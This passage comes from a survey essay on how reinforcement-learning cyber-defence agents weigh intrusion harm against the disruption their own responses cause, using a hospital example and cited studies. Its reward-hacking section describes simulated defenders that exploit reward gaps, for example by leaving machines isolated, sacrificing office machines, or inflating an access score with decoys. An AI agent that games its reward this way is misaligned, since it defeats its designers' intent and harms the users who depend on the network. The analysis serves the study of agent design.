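However, the reported rewards don't fit that explanation well. An agent that is right in 44% of randomly drawn states should lose an average of 1.2 points per answer. But SARSA's reward in the first version settled at about +48 per episode, close to the +52 of PPO, which answered every case correctly. The accuracy test or the code may have had a fault, so the low scores are weak evidence against SARSA.

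The perfect scores are also weak evidence that an agent can judge proportionality. The same 54 states appear in training and in the test, and the expert rule determines every correct answer, so accuracy measures how well the agent reproduces the rule. A lookup table containing the rule would score 100% without any training. If the rule were wrong about a case, the agent would be marked correct for repeating the mistake. Maathuis acknowledges possible overfitting and suggests testing with other variables and data.

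She also leaves uncertain and incomplete information to future work, although real planners would rarely have anything else. If each of the four facts independently had a 90% chance of being right, all four would be right only 66% of the time. Some errors wouldn't change the verdict, but knowing the rule perfectly wouldn't correct the ones that did.

Including psychological harm raised the number of disproportionate states from 20 to 22. The increase came from a change to the rule, which the agent then learned, and not from the agent discovering that psychological harm matters. Still, writing a rule for every state has an advantage, because a lawyer can see which verdicts have changed and object to them.

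The boundaries between low, medium and high are harder to dispute because the rule does not define them. The academics surveyed by Statman and colleagues disagreed widely about how many civilian deaths are acceptable. People who disagree that much could easily put the same attack in different categories, and the agent would then give them different verdicts even if it applied the rule without error.

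### Weighing a response against the damage

Many early intrusion response systems for computer networks linked each type of alert to a fixed response, which Toth and Kruegel (2002) criticized as inflexible. Cost-sensitive intrusion response instead compares the cost of a response with the damage an intrusion could do. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues (2002) proposed an early, simple version in which the system responds if the damage is at least as large as the cost of responding, and otherwise only logs the event.

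They gave illegal root access a damage score of 100 and a response cost of 40 or 60, depending on the attacker's technique. A denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable, scored 30 for damage and 10 or 15 for the response. A probe, in which someone scans the network for information, scored 2 for damage and 5 or 7 for the response, so the system would only log it.

Lee and colleagues also multiply the damage by the importance of the target, which ranges from 1 for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall. But they multiply the response cost by the same number, so importance doesn't change which is larger. For a simple denial-of-service attack, the damage and response cost are 150 and 50 points on a firewall and 30 and 10 on a workstation, so the decision is the same. The importance of a machine can affect the decision only if the designer scales damage and response cost differently.

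Lee and colleagues tested the rule on recorded traffic from a simulated military network. Across six versions of their detector, the total cost was 24,646 to 25,776 points with the rule and 27,105 to 28,255 when the detectors responded to every intrusion they found. Ignoring low-cost attacks therefore reduced the total by about 9%, although the researchers had assigned the costs themselves.

The rule compares the response with the worst possible damage and doesn't consider how likely the intrusion is. In the hospital, it would compare 40 units of damage with 8 for isolation, so the agent would isolate the server whenever its detector reported an intrusion, whether p was 0.55 or 0.95. Lee and colleagues add a penalty for disrupting legitimate work after a false alarm, but they use it to evaluate the system afterwards, not to choose the response.

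They also admit that damage and response costs may have no common unit. They suggest first deciding which intrusions the system should ignore, then choosing numbers that produce this result. For example, if a probe causes 2 points of damage and the system should ignore it, the designer can set the response cost to 20. The calculation then only confirms the designer's earlier decision. Stakhanova and her co-authors later proposed measurements for these costs, and they too describe consistent measurement as a challenge.

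### The ratio test and the marginal test

A designer can add the missing probability by using expected harm in the ratio test, so that a response passes if it averts at least as much expected harm as it causes. When p is 0.3, isolating the hospital server averts 11.4 units of expected harm (0.95 × 40 × 0.3) and causes 8, so it passes with a ratio of about 1.4.

But removing the process would avert 7.2 units of harm and cause only 1. Isolation therefore averts 4.2 more units than removal but causes 7 more. A response passes the marginal test only if the extra harm it averts, compared with a milder alternative, is at least as great as the extra harm it causes. Isolation fails this test at p = 0.3 but passes both tests at p = 0.9.

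| | p = 0.3 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted by isolation | 11.4 | 34.2 |
| Harm caused by isolation | 8 | 8 |
| Ratio test | Pass | Pass |
| Extra harm averted compared with removal | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| Extra harm caused compared with removal | 7 | 7 |
| Marginal test | Fail | Pass |

The ratio test gives the wrong answer at p = 0.3 because it counts stopping an intrusion as a benefit of isolation even when removal would also have stopped it. The two tests give different answers whenever p is between about 0.21 and 0.5, a range that includes many of the uncertain alerts an agent would face.

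The marginal test is closely related to minimizing expected harm. Let C be the harm a response causes and A the expected harm it averts. Isolation passes against removal if

C(isolate) − C(remove) ≤ A(isolate) − A(remove)

Rearranging gives C(isolate) − A(isolate) ≤ C(remove) − A(remove). If we add 40p, the expected harm of an intrusion with no response, to both sides, each side equals the expected total harm of its action. A response that passes the marginal test against every alternative therefore minimizes expected total harm.

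This means the test partly covers necessity, because a milder option that works almost as well will usually be chosen. However, the test gives no extra protection to the people on the wards. If a designer required the extra benefit to be 1.5 times the extra harm, the threshold for isolation would rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

A ratio can also lead to the opposite mistake if the agent uses it to rank responses. Debar (2015), in *Towards a quantitative approach to attack response*, presents an index that he credits to Kheir and colleagues, called return on response investment:

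index = 100 × (impact with no response − combined impact of intrusion and response − operating cost) / (collateral damage + operating cost)

With no operating cost and p at 0.9, isolation scores 100 × (36 − 9.8)/8, or about 328, and removal scores 100 × (36 − 15.4)/1 = 2,060. An agent that picked the highest score would remove the process, even though removal leaves 15.4 units of expected harm and isolation leaves 9.8. Removal scores higher at every probability above zero because the score is divided by collateral damage, which is much smaller for removal.

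Debar notes that the index is hard to evaluate when the agent does nothing. If the agent only monitors the server and this has no operating cost, the index is zero divided by zero. He also notes that the absolute impacts are hard to estimate.

*A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) applies a similar comparison to repeated decisions by a defender that can wait, use a defensive countermeasure or reset the system. If an attempted intrusion causes the defender no loss unless it succeeds, the best policy is to reset if resetting causes little loss, use the countermeasure if only the countermeasure causes little loss, and wait if both cause large losses. When both actions work only some of the time, even a countermeasure that causes no loss can be worse than a reset that causes a small enough loss. Similarly, in the hospital case, if removal caused no harm and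 p were 0.3, isolation would still be better if it caused less than 4.2 units of harm.

### Costs over a whole attack

The tests above treat each decision separately, but an intrusion left alone can keep causing harm and get worse. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) studies this on a simulated industrial network with three supervisory computers and two water tanks. At each step, a computer adds 0.2 to the defender's penalty if the attacker has scanned it, 1.5 if the attacker has broken in, and 3.5 if the attacker has also learned how it controls the tanks. A corrupted tank process adds 10. Resetting a computer adds 2, and resetting a process adds 3.

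Le and Stadler compared their learned defender with a rule that resembles a one-step ratio test. The rule multiplies the cost of each possible state by its probability, adds up the results, and resets a component if the total exceeds a threshold based on the reset cost. If the threshold equals the reset cost, the rule resets a process when the probability of corruption exceeds 0.3. But it never resets a computer for a break-in alone, because the break-in's cost of 1.5 is less than the reset cost of 2.

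Leaving the computer alone has a lower cost for one step, but over two steps the break-in costs at least 3, and the attacker may also learn how to tamper with the tanks. A policy trained on the total cost of an episode can account for this, which probably helps explain why Le and Stadler's best learned defender consistently had lower costs than the rule against all three simulated attackers. But they did not model operational safety, so resetting a tank has the same cost at a harmless moment as at a dangerous one.

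*ADAPTD* (2026) measures the harm caused by a response in more detail. It assigns a value to the connection between each pair of subnetworks and penalizes the defender by that value for blocking traffic between them. It also penalizes reinstalling components that no attacker had compromised. A hospital could use this method to penalize cutting off a ward more than cutting off the billing office. However, *ADAPTD* measures lost connections as lost revenue, so a connection that patients depend on would count for little if it earned the hospital no money.

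### A test with realistic false alarms

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence about how such calculations work in practice. The researchers built a network of 37 virtual machines, with simulated employees who exchanged emails and opened files, and attacked it for two hours at a time. An outside party rated the machines from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At each step, the defender's penalty was the sum of the confidentiality and integrity ratings of every machine the attacker controlled, the full availability rating of each machine the defender had shut down, and half the availability rating of each machine it had isolated.

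The researchers tested two learned agents, one of which was trained with noise (some false and missing alerts). They also tested a simple rule-based agent that acted on every alert, an agent that did nothing, and five people experienced in analysing logs. One version of the attacker, called Guided, took the fastest route to the payroll machine, while the other, Exploratory, spread more widely.

The next table applies the ratio test to their average results with simulated employees present. The harm averted is the attack cost when the defender did nothing minus the attack cost with the listed defender.

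| Defender | Guided: harm averted | Guided: cost of defence | Exploratory: harm averted | Exploratory: cost of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with noise | 1,228 | 4,157 | 7,843 | 5,565 |
| Learned without noise | 1,448 | 11,770 | 9,060 | 12,456 |
| Simple rule | 1,404 | 8,046 | 8,825 | 10,107 |
| People | 742 | 815 | 9,069 | 1,069 |

Every defender fails the ratio test against the Guided attacker, although the people come close to passing. Doing nothing had the lowest total cost against this attacker because it took over few valuable machines. Against the Exploratory attacker, the people pass easily and the agent trained with noise also passes, but the agent trained without noise fails. That agent also fails the marginal test, because it averts 1,217 more units than the agent trained with noise but costs 6,891 more.

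The human results come from only three people against the Guided attacker and two against the Exploratory one, so the exact figures could easily change. But the gap in the cost of defence is large, and Nyberg and colleagues explain that people were best at avoiding false alerts. The simulated employees' ordinary work triggered alerts, and the agents responded by disabling machines. Better estimates of whether an attack was real would have prevented much of this harm without changing the costs.

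The costs still affect which defender looks best. The agent trained with noise would be better than doing nothing only if harm from the Guided attack counted about 3.4 times as much. Setting the cost of isolating a machine at half that of shutting it down is also an assumption. It may be reasonable for an office computer whose user can keep working offline, but a hospital records server is of little use to wards that cannot reach it. Nyberg and colleagues warn that a single cost figure may not capture what users and operators need.

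## Ethics as a term in the reward

A proportionality test compares harms when an alert arrives. A designer can instead include the harm of a response in the training reward, so that the agent learns to avoid it over millions of practice steps. The simplest version adds one term:

reward = −(harm from intrusions) − w × (harm from the agent's own actions)

The weight w sets how many units of intrusion harm the agent should accept to avoid one unit of disruption. In the same way, designers can add bonuses for confidentiality, integrity and availability, or penalties derived from legal norms.

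### One weight in the hospital

For the hospital's records server, the penalty is now w + 16p for removing the suspect process and 8w + 2p for isolating the server. Isolation is better when 7w is less than 14p, that is, when p exceeds w/2. The threshold is 0.5 if w is 1, as before, and 1 if w is 2, which is why the agent never isolated the server when the weight was doubled in the earlier duty-based formula.

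The next table shows the average harm per alert if every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common.

| w | When the agent isolates | Average disruption | Average harm from intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | p above 0.25 | 6.23 | 1.44 |
| 1 | p above 0.5 | 4.46 | 2.77 |
| 1.5 | p above 0.75 | 2.69 | 4.98 |
| 2 | never | 0.92 | 8.08 |

Raising w from 1 to 2 cuts disruption by about 80% but nearly triples the harm from intrusions. Each row is the best possible policy for a designer who accepts that row's trade-off between disruption and harm, so training can't determine which trade-off is right.

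In practice, the exchange rate is often spread over several numbers. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 25 specialists. Its example of a typical reward is −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 for restoring a machine and +0.1 for not intervening. Restoring a machine therefore scores 1.1 points less than not intervening. Suppose the −2 penalty applies at every step while the machine is compromised. Restoring it is then worthwhile when p, the probability that it is compromised, exceeds 0.55 if this would keep the attacker out for one step, or 0.055 if it would keep the attacker out for ten. The same penalty can therefore lead to few false alarms or many, depending on how quickly attackers return.

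### Reward hacking

An agent can also earn a good score in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. The agent need not intend to cheat, because training reinforces whatever raises the total reward, including behaviour that avoids a penalty while still causing the harm the penalty was meant to prevent.

The Yawning Titan reward described earlier has such a gap. Besides the penalties of 10 points for isolating a machine and 1 for restoring one, Bates and colleagues list a bonus of 0.5 for doing nothing and no reward or penalty for reconnecting a machine. Suppose an attacker keeps breaking into the same machine. Over eight steps, an agent that restores it every time loses 8 points, while one that isolates it once and then does nothing loses only 6.5, and the advantage grows with every further step. The agent then has no reason to reconnect the machine,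 although its users lose more work the longer it stays isolated. A penalty for each step of disconnection would reflect that harm more accurately.

Gaps in the simulator can have the same effect. Hicks and colleagues warn that a defender trained without simulated users may learn to protect the network by disrupting normal traffic. If nobody in the simulator needs the network, cutting it off does no visible harm.

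### Rewarding only the goal

Bates and colleagues instead tested dropping most of the penalties and rewarding only the overall goal. A dense reward penalizes or credits the agent at nearly every step, while a sparse reward is zero unless a particular condition holds.

The researchers used two simulators, Yawning Titan and MiniCAGE, a faster and corrected version of CAGE 2. In Yawning Titan, they set up chains of 2 to 50 machines and an attacker that attacked in 90% of steps and never failed. The defender could scan the network, restore a machine or, in an extended version, place a decoy. In MiniCAGE, the defenders faced the B-line attacker. For each combination of reward and settings, the researchers trained 25 agents independently and evaluated the finished policies over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

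Comparing agents trained on different rewards requires a common measure. Bates and colleagues counted the compromised machines during each step and at the end of it, and took the larger number as the "ground truth" score, where lower is better. If an attacker holds three machines until the defender restores one at the end of the step, the score is 3, whereas the usual count would be 2.

| Reward | Yawning Titan: average | MiniCAGE: average | MiniCAGE: worst 5% |
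|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive: +1 when no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse negative: −1 when the attacker reaches its goal | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Both of the above | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Dense: −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 | not tested | not tested |
| Dense, with penalties for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

For MiniCAGE, the last row is the standard CAGE 2 reward. The sparse positive reward in MiniCAGE also requires the attacker to be confined to the user zone. The Yawning Titan figures are for proximal policy optimisation with decoys available.

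The two rewards with a positive term did much better than the dense ones in Yawning Titan. With 50 machines and the attacker moving first, both produced the best possible policy in all 25 training runs, while the dense rewards never did. When the order of moves was random, which is more realistic, scores were much worse for every reward, although the same two still scored highest.

The evidence from MiniCAGE is weaker. The 95% confidence interval for the sparse positive reward (1.24 to 1.34) slightly overlaps the one for the standard reward (1.31 to 1.51). The worst cases were also worse under the sparse rewards.

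The sparse negative reward did badly because a defender sees the penalty less often as it improves, and so has less to learn from. The positive reward avoids this problem in these simulators because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent earns the reward early and often. Bates and colleagues don't claim that sparse rewards are better in every field.

### Fewer restorations, and who bears them

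Bates and colleagues also conclude that sparse rewards aligned with the goal can lead agents to use costly actions sparingly without explicit penalties. In MiniCAGE, agents trained on the sparse positive reward restored machines about 66 times per episode, compared with about 86 times for agents trained on the standard reward, which deducts a point for each restoration.

This result does not fully carry over to Yawning Titan. When the attacker moved first, the sparse positive agents restored a machine at every step, while agents with action penalties did so in 81% of steps. When the defender moved first, the sparse positive agents relied on decoys and restored less than one machine per episode. Their reward did not discourage disrupting users, so they restored few machines only when decoys protected the network just as well.

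The standard agents in MiniCAGE may also be a weak comparison. They lost about 99 points per episode on their own reward, roughly 86 of them for restorations, while Le and Stadler's best defender lost 12.82 against the same attacker in slightly different software. Bates and colleagues used default training settings, so better training might have reduced restorations without a new reward.

The totals also hide a large change in who was affected. The table shows averages per episode in MiniCAGE.

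| | Sparse positive reward | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Restorations of user computers | 62.93 | 16.31 |
| Restorations in the office zone | 3.01 | 57.36 |
| Restorations of the operational server | 0.38 | 11.91 |
| Attacker's root access to user computers | 20.64 | 4.20 |
| Attacker's root access in the office zone | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Attacker's root access to the operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
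| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Under the sparse reward, most restorations and break-ins affected employees' computers instead of shared servers. If the agent spread its restorations evenly over the five user computers, each employee would be interrupted about every eighth step. Total disruption could still be lower, because the agent restored user computers about 47 more times but servers 66 fewer times. It would be higher only if restoring a server did less than about 70% as much harm as restoring a user computer, which seems unlikely.

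Bates and colleagues consider this pattern better aligned with security, since user computers have the fewest privileges on the network. But neither the reward nor the ground-truth score reflects how many people depend on each machine, or whether the same few people bear most of the harm. The attacker also disrupted the operational server about nine times as often under the sparse reward, which in a hospital could outweigh all the other differences.

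The standard reward may also have distorted the agents' behaviour. Agents trained on it almost always protected the operational server but often let the attacker hold machines in the office zone. Bates and colleagues suggest that sacrificing those machines, which keeps the attacker stuck near its target, may be the best way to earn the standard reward. They consider such a defence untenable in a real network. This is only one of their possible explanations, but if it is right, the agents were hacking the reward.

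### Goals that no ordinary reward can express

Better reward values could fix many of these problems, but some goals can't be expressed by any choice of values. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied the standard kind of reward, called a Markov reward, which depends on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on earlier history. They treated a goal as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the goal if every acceptable policy earns a higher total than every unacceptable one. They proved that some sets of acceptable policies can't be expressed by any Markov reward.

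Suppose two hospital departments, A and B, have identical alerts, and the hospital requires the agent to treat them alike by isolating both or neither. Assume that isolating one doesn't affect what happens in the other. Let x be the change in total reward from isolating A, and y the change from isolating B.

| Policy | Total reward compared with isolating neither | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate neither | 0 | Yes |
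| Isolate A only | x | No |
| Isolate B only | y | No |
| Isolate both | x + y | Yes |

If a Markov reward gives x for isolating department A and y for isolating department B, it can't favor equal treatment in every case. Isolating neither must score higher than isolating only A, so x must be negative. But isolating both must score higher than isolating only B, so x + y must be greater than y, which makes x positive. No value of x meets both conditions, because the reward adds up what happens in each department, while equal treatment depends on the combination.

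Abel and colleagues use the opposite example, in which an agent with two actions must take a different one in each of two states. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, but it can be any direction.

The limit matters only when the hospital values equal treatment for its own sake. If the hospital knows that isolating both departments is right, the designer can make x and y positive. If isolation does the same good and harm in each department, x and y are equal and the agent will treat the departments alike without a fairness term. But if isolating A adds 3 points to the reward and isolating B subtracts 1, the agent will isolate only A. The designer could change these numbers to prevent that, but no Markov reward can make both equal policies better than both unequal ones. Hiding the departments' names from the agent would force it to treat them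 alike, but it would also hide which one was performing surgery.

The designer can overcome this limit by adding memory to the state. If the state records what the agent did in department A, the reward can penalize a different choice in B. But the state grows with the number of decisions to remember, which makes learning harder. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists other methods that can express goals of this kind, including reward machines, which track events and change the reward in response. Another method applies a curved function to the total. For example, if the agent earns 1 point for each isolated department and the designer scores the total n as (n − 1)², isolating neither or both scores 1 and isolating only one scores 0. But someone has to know in advance that equal treatment matters and choose a function that captures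 it.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) restates another counterexample from Abel and colleagues, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. Both always earn the same total reward, so no reward function can favour one over the other. For example, two security agents might never gain access to outside networks during training. If one would attack an innocent company's server given access and the other would not, they would still earn the same reward. A designer who cares about the difference has to include situations with outside access in the simulator.

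Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It requires a complete model of the environment, which nobody has for a real network. They prove that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward for both. A company that sells one defender to many hospitals therefore can't assume that a reward designed for one network will express the same goal in another.

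### Keeping the objectives separate

A reward can also have several components that the agent does not add together. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that such a reward can characterize any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the example, one component could be the number of isolations of A minus the number of isolations of B, and the other could be the reverse. Equal treatment makes both components zero and unequal treatment makes one negative, so the designer only has to require that neither falls below zero.

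Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses separate rewards to show how much of one objective each compromise gives up for another. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to an enlarged CAGE 2 network with nine user computers and six office servers. One objective was the standard CAGE 2 reward. The other measured users' access by counting how many ports, or entry points to services, a simulated user could reach on randomly chosen machines. The researchers trained an agent for each of 11 weightings of the two objectives, in steps of 0.1, and ran each agent for 1,000 episodes. The table gives the average results for three of them.

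| Weight on defence | Weight on access | Points lost on defence | Access score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 687 | 2,360 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0 | 1 | 4,577 | 5,498 |

The middle policy doubles users' access compared with the first. The third gives only 14% more access than the middle one and almost quadruples the loss on defence. A hospital's managers could use these known results to choose a policy instead of guessing a weight before training, but they would still have to decide which trade-off to accept. O'Driscoll and colleagues describe the middle policy's effect on security as minimal, yet its loss on defence is 69% higher than the first policy's.

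The access measure could also lead to reward hacking. It counts the ports users can reach rather than the work they can do, and the defender can open more ports by starting services. The only services a CAGE 2 defender can start are decoys, so an agent could raise its access score by adding fake services that no employee needs.

Weighted sums can also miss reasonable compromises entirely. At p = 0.8, removing the process in the hospital causes 1 unit of disruption and leaves 12.8 units of expected intrusion harm. Isolating the server causes 8 and leaves 1.6. Suppose the agent could also isolate the server from non-urgent wards only, which causes 5 and leaves 8. Many people might prefer this partial isolation, but no value of w would select it. Removal has a lower weighted total than partial isolation whenever w is above 1.2, and full isolation does whenever w is below about 2.1. O'Driscoll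 and colleagues also tried Chebyshev weighting, which can find such compromises because it focuses on the objective that falls furthest short. It gave slightly better results for some policies, but more of the policies clustered at the extremes.

Each weighting needed a separate agent, which took about four hours to train, and the number of combinations grows quickly with more objectives. The researchers also trained a single network meant to produce any trade-off. Training took 48 hours, and the network behaved much the same whatever trade-off they requested, probably because the random behaviour of users and attackers made it hard to tell whether results came from the agent's decisions or from chance.

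A lexicographic reward replaces the weights with a ranking of objectives. The agent optimizes the most important objective first and uses the next one only to choose among policies that do equally well on the first. O'Driscoll and colleagues tried this briefly, but training was slow and the returns were lower than with weights. In the hospital, an agent that ranks preventing intrusions first isolates the server at any p above zero, while an agent that ranks avoiding disruption first only ever monitors.

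The designer can soften the ranking by allowing some slack. For example, the agent could choose the least disruptive action that leaves at most 7 units more intrusion harm than the safest one. Removal leaves 14p more than isolation, so the agent would isolate only when p exceeded 0.5, just as it does when w is 1. With a slack of 14, the agent would never isolate, just as with a weight of 2. The slack therefore has much the same effect as the exchange rate that the ranking removed.

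### Voting between moral theories

The choice of objectives also depends on a moral theory, and designers may be unsure which theory is right. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) give each theory its own reward and a credence, the degree of belief that the theory is correct. The credences add up to 1.

The simplest way to combine the theories is to multiply each reward by its credence and add the results. At p = 0.8, a consequentialist theory and a duty-based theory that counts only harm inflicted by the agent might score the hospital's options like this:

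| Theory | Monitor | Remove | Isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | −32 | −13.8 | −9.6 |
| Duty-based | 0 | −1 | −8 |

The weighted sum favours isolation when the credence in the duty-based theory is below 0.375. But the duty-based scores have no natural unit. If the designer multiplied them all by ten, the theory would still rank the actions in the same order, but the weighted sum would favour isolation only when the credence in the theory was below about 0.06.

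*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme example. A firefighting robot can save one person in immediate danger or try to reach four people who may already have escaped. It has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, which scores the options −2 and −1, and 1% credence in a duty-based theory, which scores them −1,000 and −10,000. The weighted totals are −11.98 and −100.99, so the robot saves the one person, as the duty-based theory recommends, despite having only 1% credence in that theory.

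Ecoffet and Lehman try to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the scale of its rewards. Their first method, Nash voting, gives each theory the same budget of votes to cast for or against actions during an episode. The program multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and carries out the winning action. The theories learn to vote as if they were competing players.

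The researchers tested the method in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which an agent can redirect a runaway trolley away from several people and towards someone else. When there was only one decision, each theory's whole budget went to the action it ranked highest, so the theory with the higher credence determined the choice regardless of how many people were in danger. The method also never chose a compromise that no theory ranked first. In the hospital, it would isolate the server or only monitor it, but never remove the process.

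Their second method, variance voting, rescales each theory's scores so that they vary by the same amount on average. For the table above, it would select removal whenever the credence in the duty-based theory was between about 0.18 and 0.87. Multiplying one theory's scores by ten would not change the selection. In the grid worlds, the method produced compromises, and its results depended on the number of people in danger.

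However, an option that no theory favours can change its decision. When Ecoffet and Lehman added an action that would harm a large number of people, the agent often stopped redirecting the trolley, even though neither theory ever favoured the new action. The harmful option stretched the utilitarian scores more than the duty-based ones, so rescaling shrank the utilitarian preference between the remaining options. Nash voting didn't have this problem. Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that every non-random voting rule has at least one of three flaws: it lets irrelevant options affect the result, it sometimes picks an option when every voter prefers another, or it lets one voter decide everything.

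Choosing which actions a security agent can take is a moral choice, because adding an option to wipe every server could change how often the agent isolates one of them, even if it never wiped any. The designer also has to supply the credence in each ethical theory and the scores each theory gives to outcomes. Ecoffet and Lehman show that an agent can be trained on a range of credences, so designers can change them later without retraining. They assigned the scores by hand, which is much easier for a trolley problem with a few people than for a hospital network.

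Szabo and colleagues propose two other ways to prevent a theory with little support from dominating the decision. One discards the most extreme scores before averaging, and the other uses the median score, weighted by credence. They prove that the median completely avoids the problem. But when there are only two theories, the median is just the score from the theory with the higher credence, so the stakes have no effect, as in Nash voting with a single decision.

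A later paper, *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026), argues that credences should depend on the situation. An agent with little time or computing power may predict consequences badly, so it should give less weight to a consequentialist theory. It should also trust rules less in situations they were not designed for. Both conditions are common during a cyber attack. The discount applied to the consequentialist theory can also differ between actions, because some consequences are easier to predict than others.

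This flexibility can lead the agent to pick an action that scores worse under every theory. Suppose a consequentialist theory scores two actions 10 and 9, a duty-based theory scores them 2 and 1, and each theory has a credence of 0.5. If the first action's consequences are hard to predict, the designer might cut the consequentialist weight for that action to a tenth. After rescaling the weights to add up to 1, the first action scores about 2.7 and the second scores 5, so the agent picks the second. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They don't necessarily consider it a mistake, but a hospital might find it hard to accept a decision that scored worse under every theory it used.

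Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, present a planner that uses numbers for a utilitarian theory and analyses duties for a duty-based one, without forcing both into one kind of score. It compares whole sequences of actions with uncertain outcomes, using the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson's method of hypothetical retrospection, which judges a choice by how defensible it would look afterwards. They tested it on a single dilemma, whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. To use such a planner on a network, a designer would have to describe the moral significance of each outcome separately for every theory.

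## Ethics as a limit on expected harm

A penalty weight sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of harm, but not how much harm it will cause in total. When w was 1, the hospital agent caused an average of 4.46 units of disruption per alert, which the designer would learn only after training. Managers may find it easier to limit the harm directly, for example by requiring that wards lose access to patient records for no more than two hours a month. A constrained MDP lets the designer train an agent under such a limit.

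It adds a second signal to an ordinary MDP. Besides the reward r, each step has a cost c, which here is the harm the agent's own actions cause. Over an episode of T steps, the agent must

maximize E[r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where E denotes the average over all the episodes a policy could produce and d is the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. Many versions also discount later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, harm at step 500 would count for less than 1% of the same harm at step 1. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, therefore adds up costs without a discount.

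### How training finds the penalty

The usual training method, called Lagrangian relaxation, turns the limit back into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier. Training tries to maximize

E[total reward] − λ × (E[total harm] − d)

by alternating between two steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy as usual, deducting λ points for each unit of harm.
2. Measure the average harm under the new policy and replace λ with λ + η × (average harm − d), or with zero if the result is negative. The step size η controls how quickly λ changes.

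If the agent does too much harm, the penalty rises. If it stays below the limit, the penalty falls.

Suppose the hospital allows an average of 3 units of disruption per alert, and every value of p is equally common. The reward is the negative of the harm from intrusions. In the table, η is 0.1, and the first step is assumed to always find the best policy for the current λ.

| Round | λ | When the agent isolates | Average disruption |
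|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | p above 0 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | p above 0.25 | 6.23 |
| 3 | 0.82 | p above 0.41 | 5.09 |
| 4 | 1.03 | p above 0.52 | 4.35 |
| 5 | 1.17 | p above 0.58 | 3.87 |
| Eventually | 1.41 | p above 0.71 | 3.00 |

Setting w to 1.41 by hand would have produced the same final policy. The multiplier is therefore an ordinary penalty weight, except that the algorithm finds it. People still have to make the ethical choice, but they make it by setting the threshold d instead of the weight. *PNAct* (2025), a paper on attacks against constrained agents, describes the threshold as "manually set".

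Real training is less orderly. If η were 0.5, λ would jump from 0 to 2.5 after one round, and the agent would stop isolating the server. The method analysed in *TCRL* (2026) converges if the learning rates are suitable and noise is limited. However, it converges only to a local optimum, so there may be a better policy that stays within the limit.

### Choosing the limit

A limit is useful because managers can compare it with something they measure. But a fixed limit d implies a different exchange rate whenever circumstances change. If intrusions became twice as harmful, the multiplier would double to 2.82 and the agent would still isolate only above 0.71. With a fixed weight of 1.41, it would start isolating at 0.35. Proportionality permits more harm against a more serious threat, so in this case the fixed weight follows the principle better than the limit.

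A limit that is too high has the opposite problem. If d were 8 or more, λ would stay at zero and the agent would isolate the server at p = 0.01. Compared with removing the process, this would add 7 units of disruption to prevent 0.14 units of expected intrusion harm. The agent receives no penalty for harm below the limit, so the limit doesn't enforce necessity. The designer could fix this by also keeping a penalty for disruption in the reward.

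Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that suitable limits are hard to identify before training because nobody has defined the trade-off with reward. Their method searches for the policy and the limits together, and can relax a limit in exchange for a penalty. This helps when the original limit turns out to be unreasonable, but someone has to decide how large the penalty should be.

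### What an average permits

Suppose the hospital lowers the limit to 1 unit per alert. An agent that isolates the server on one alert in eight and otherwise only monitors causes 8/8 = 1 unit of harm per alert on average. It meets the limit even if it isolates the server only on the weakest alerts, those with p below 0.125, where each isolation causes 8 units of harm to prevent an average of about 2.4. A proportionality rule that must hold for each act, such as the marginal test with its threshold of 0.5, would reject all of these isolations.

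A well-trained agent wouldn't behave this way, because it earns more reward by using its allowance where it prevents the most harm. The best policy under the same limit removes the process on most alerts and isolates only when p exceeds 0.99. It leaves an average of 7.9 units of intrusion harm, compared with 17.6 for an agent that isolates on a random eighth of alerts. But both policies satisfy the constraint, and the average can stay within the limit even when poor training or bad estimates of p lead to unjustified isolations.

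Even the best policy may treat identical cases differently. If every alert had p = 0.6 and the limit were 3, the best policy would isolate on two alerts in seven, chosen at random, and remove the process on the other five. Each isolation would pass the marginal test, but patients would lose access to care on some days and not others only because of the limit.

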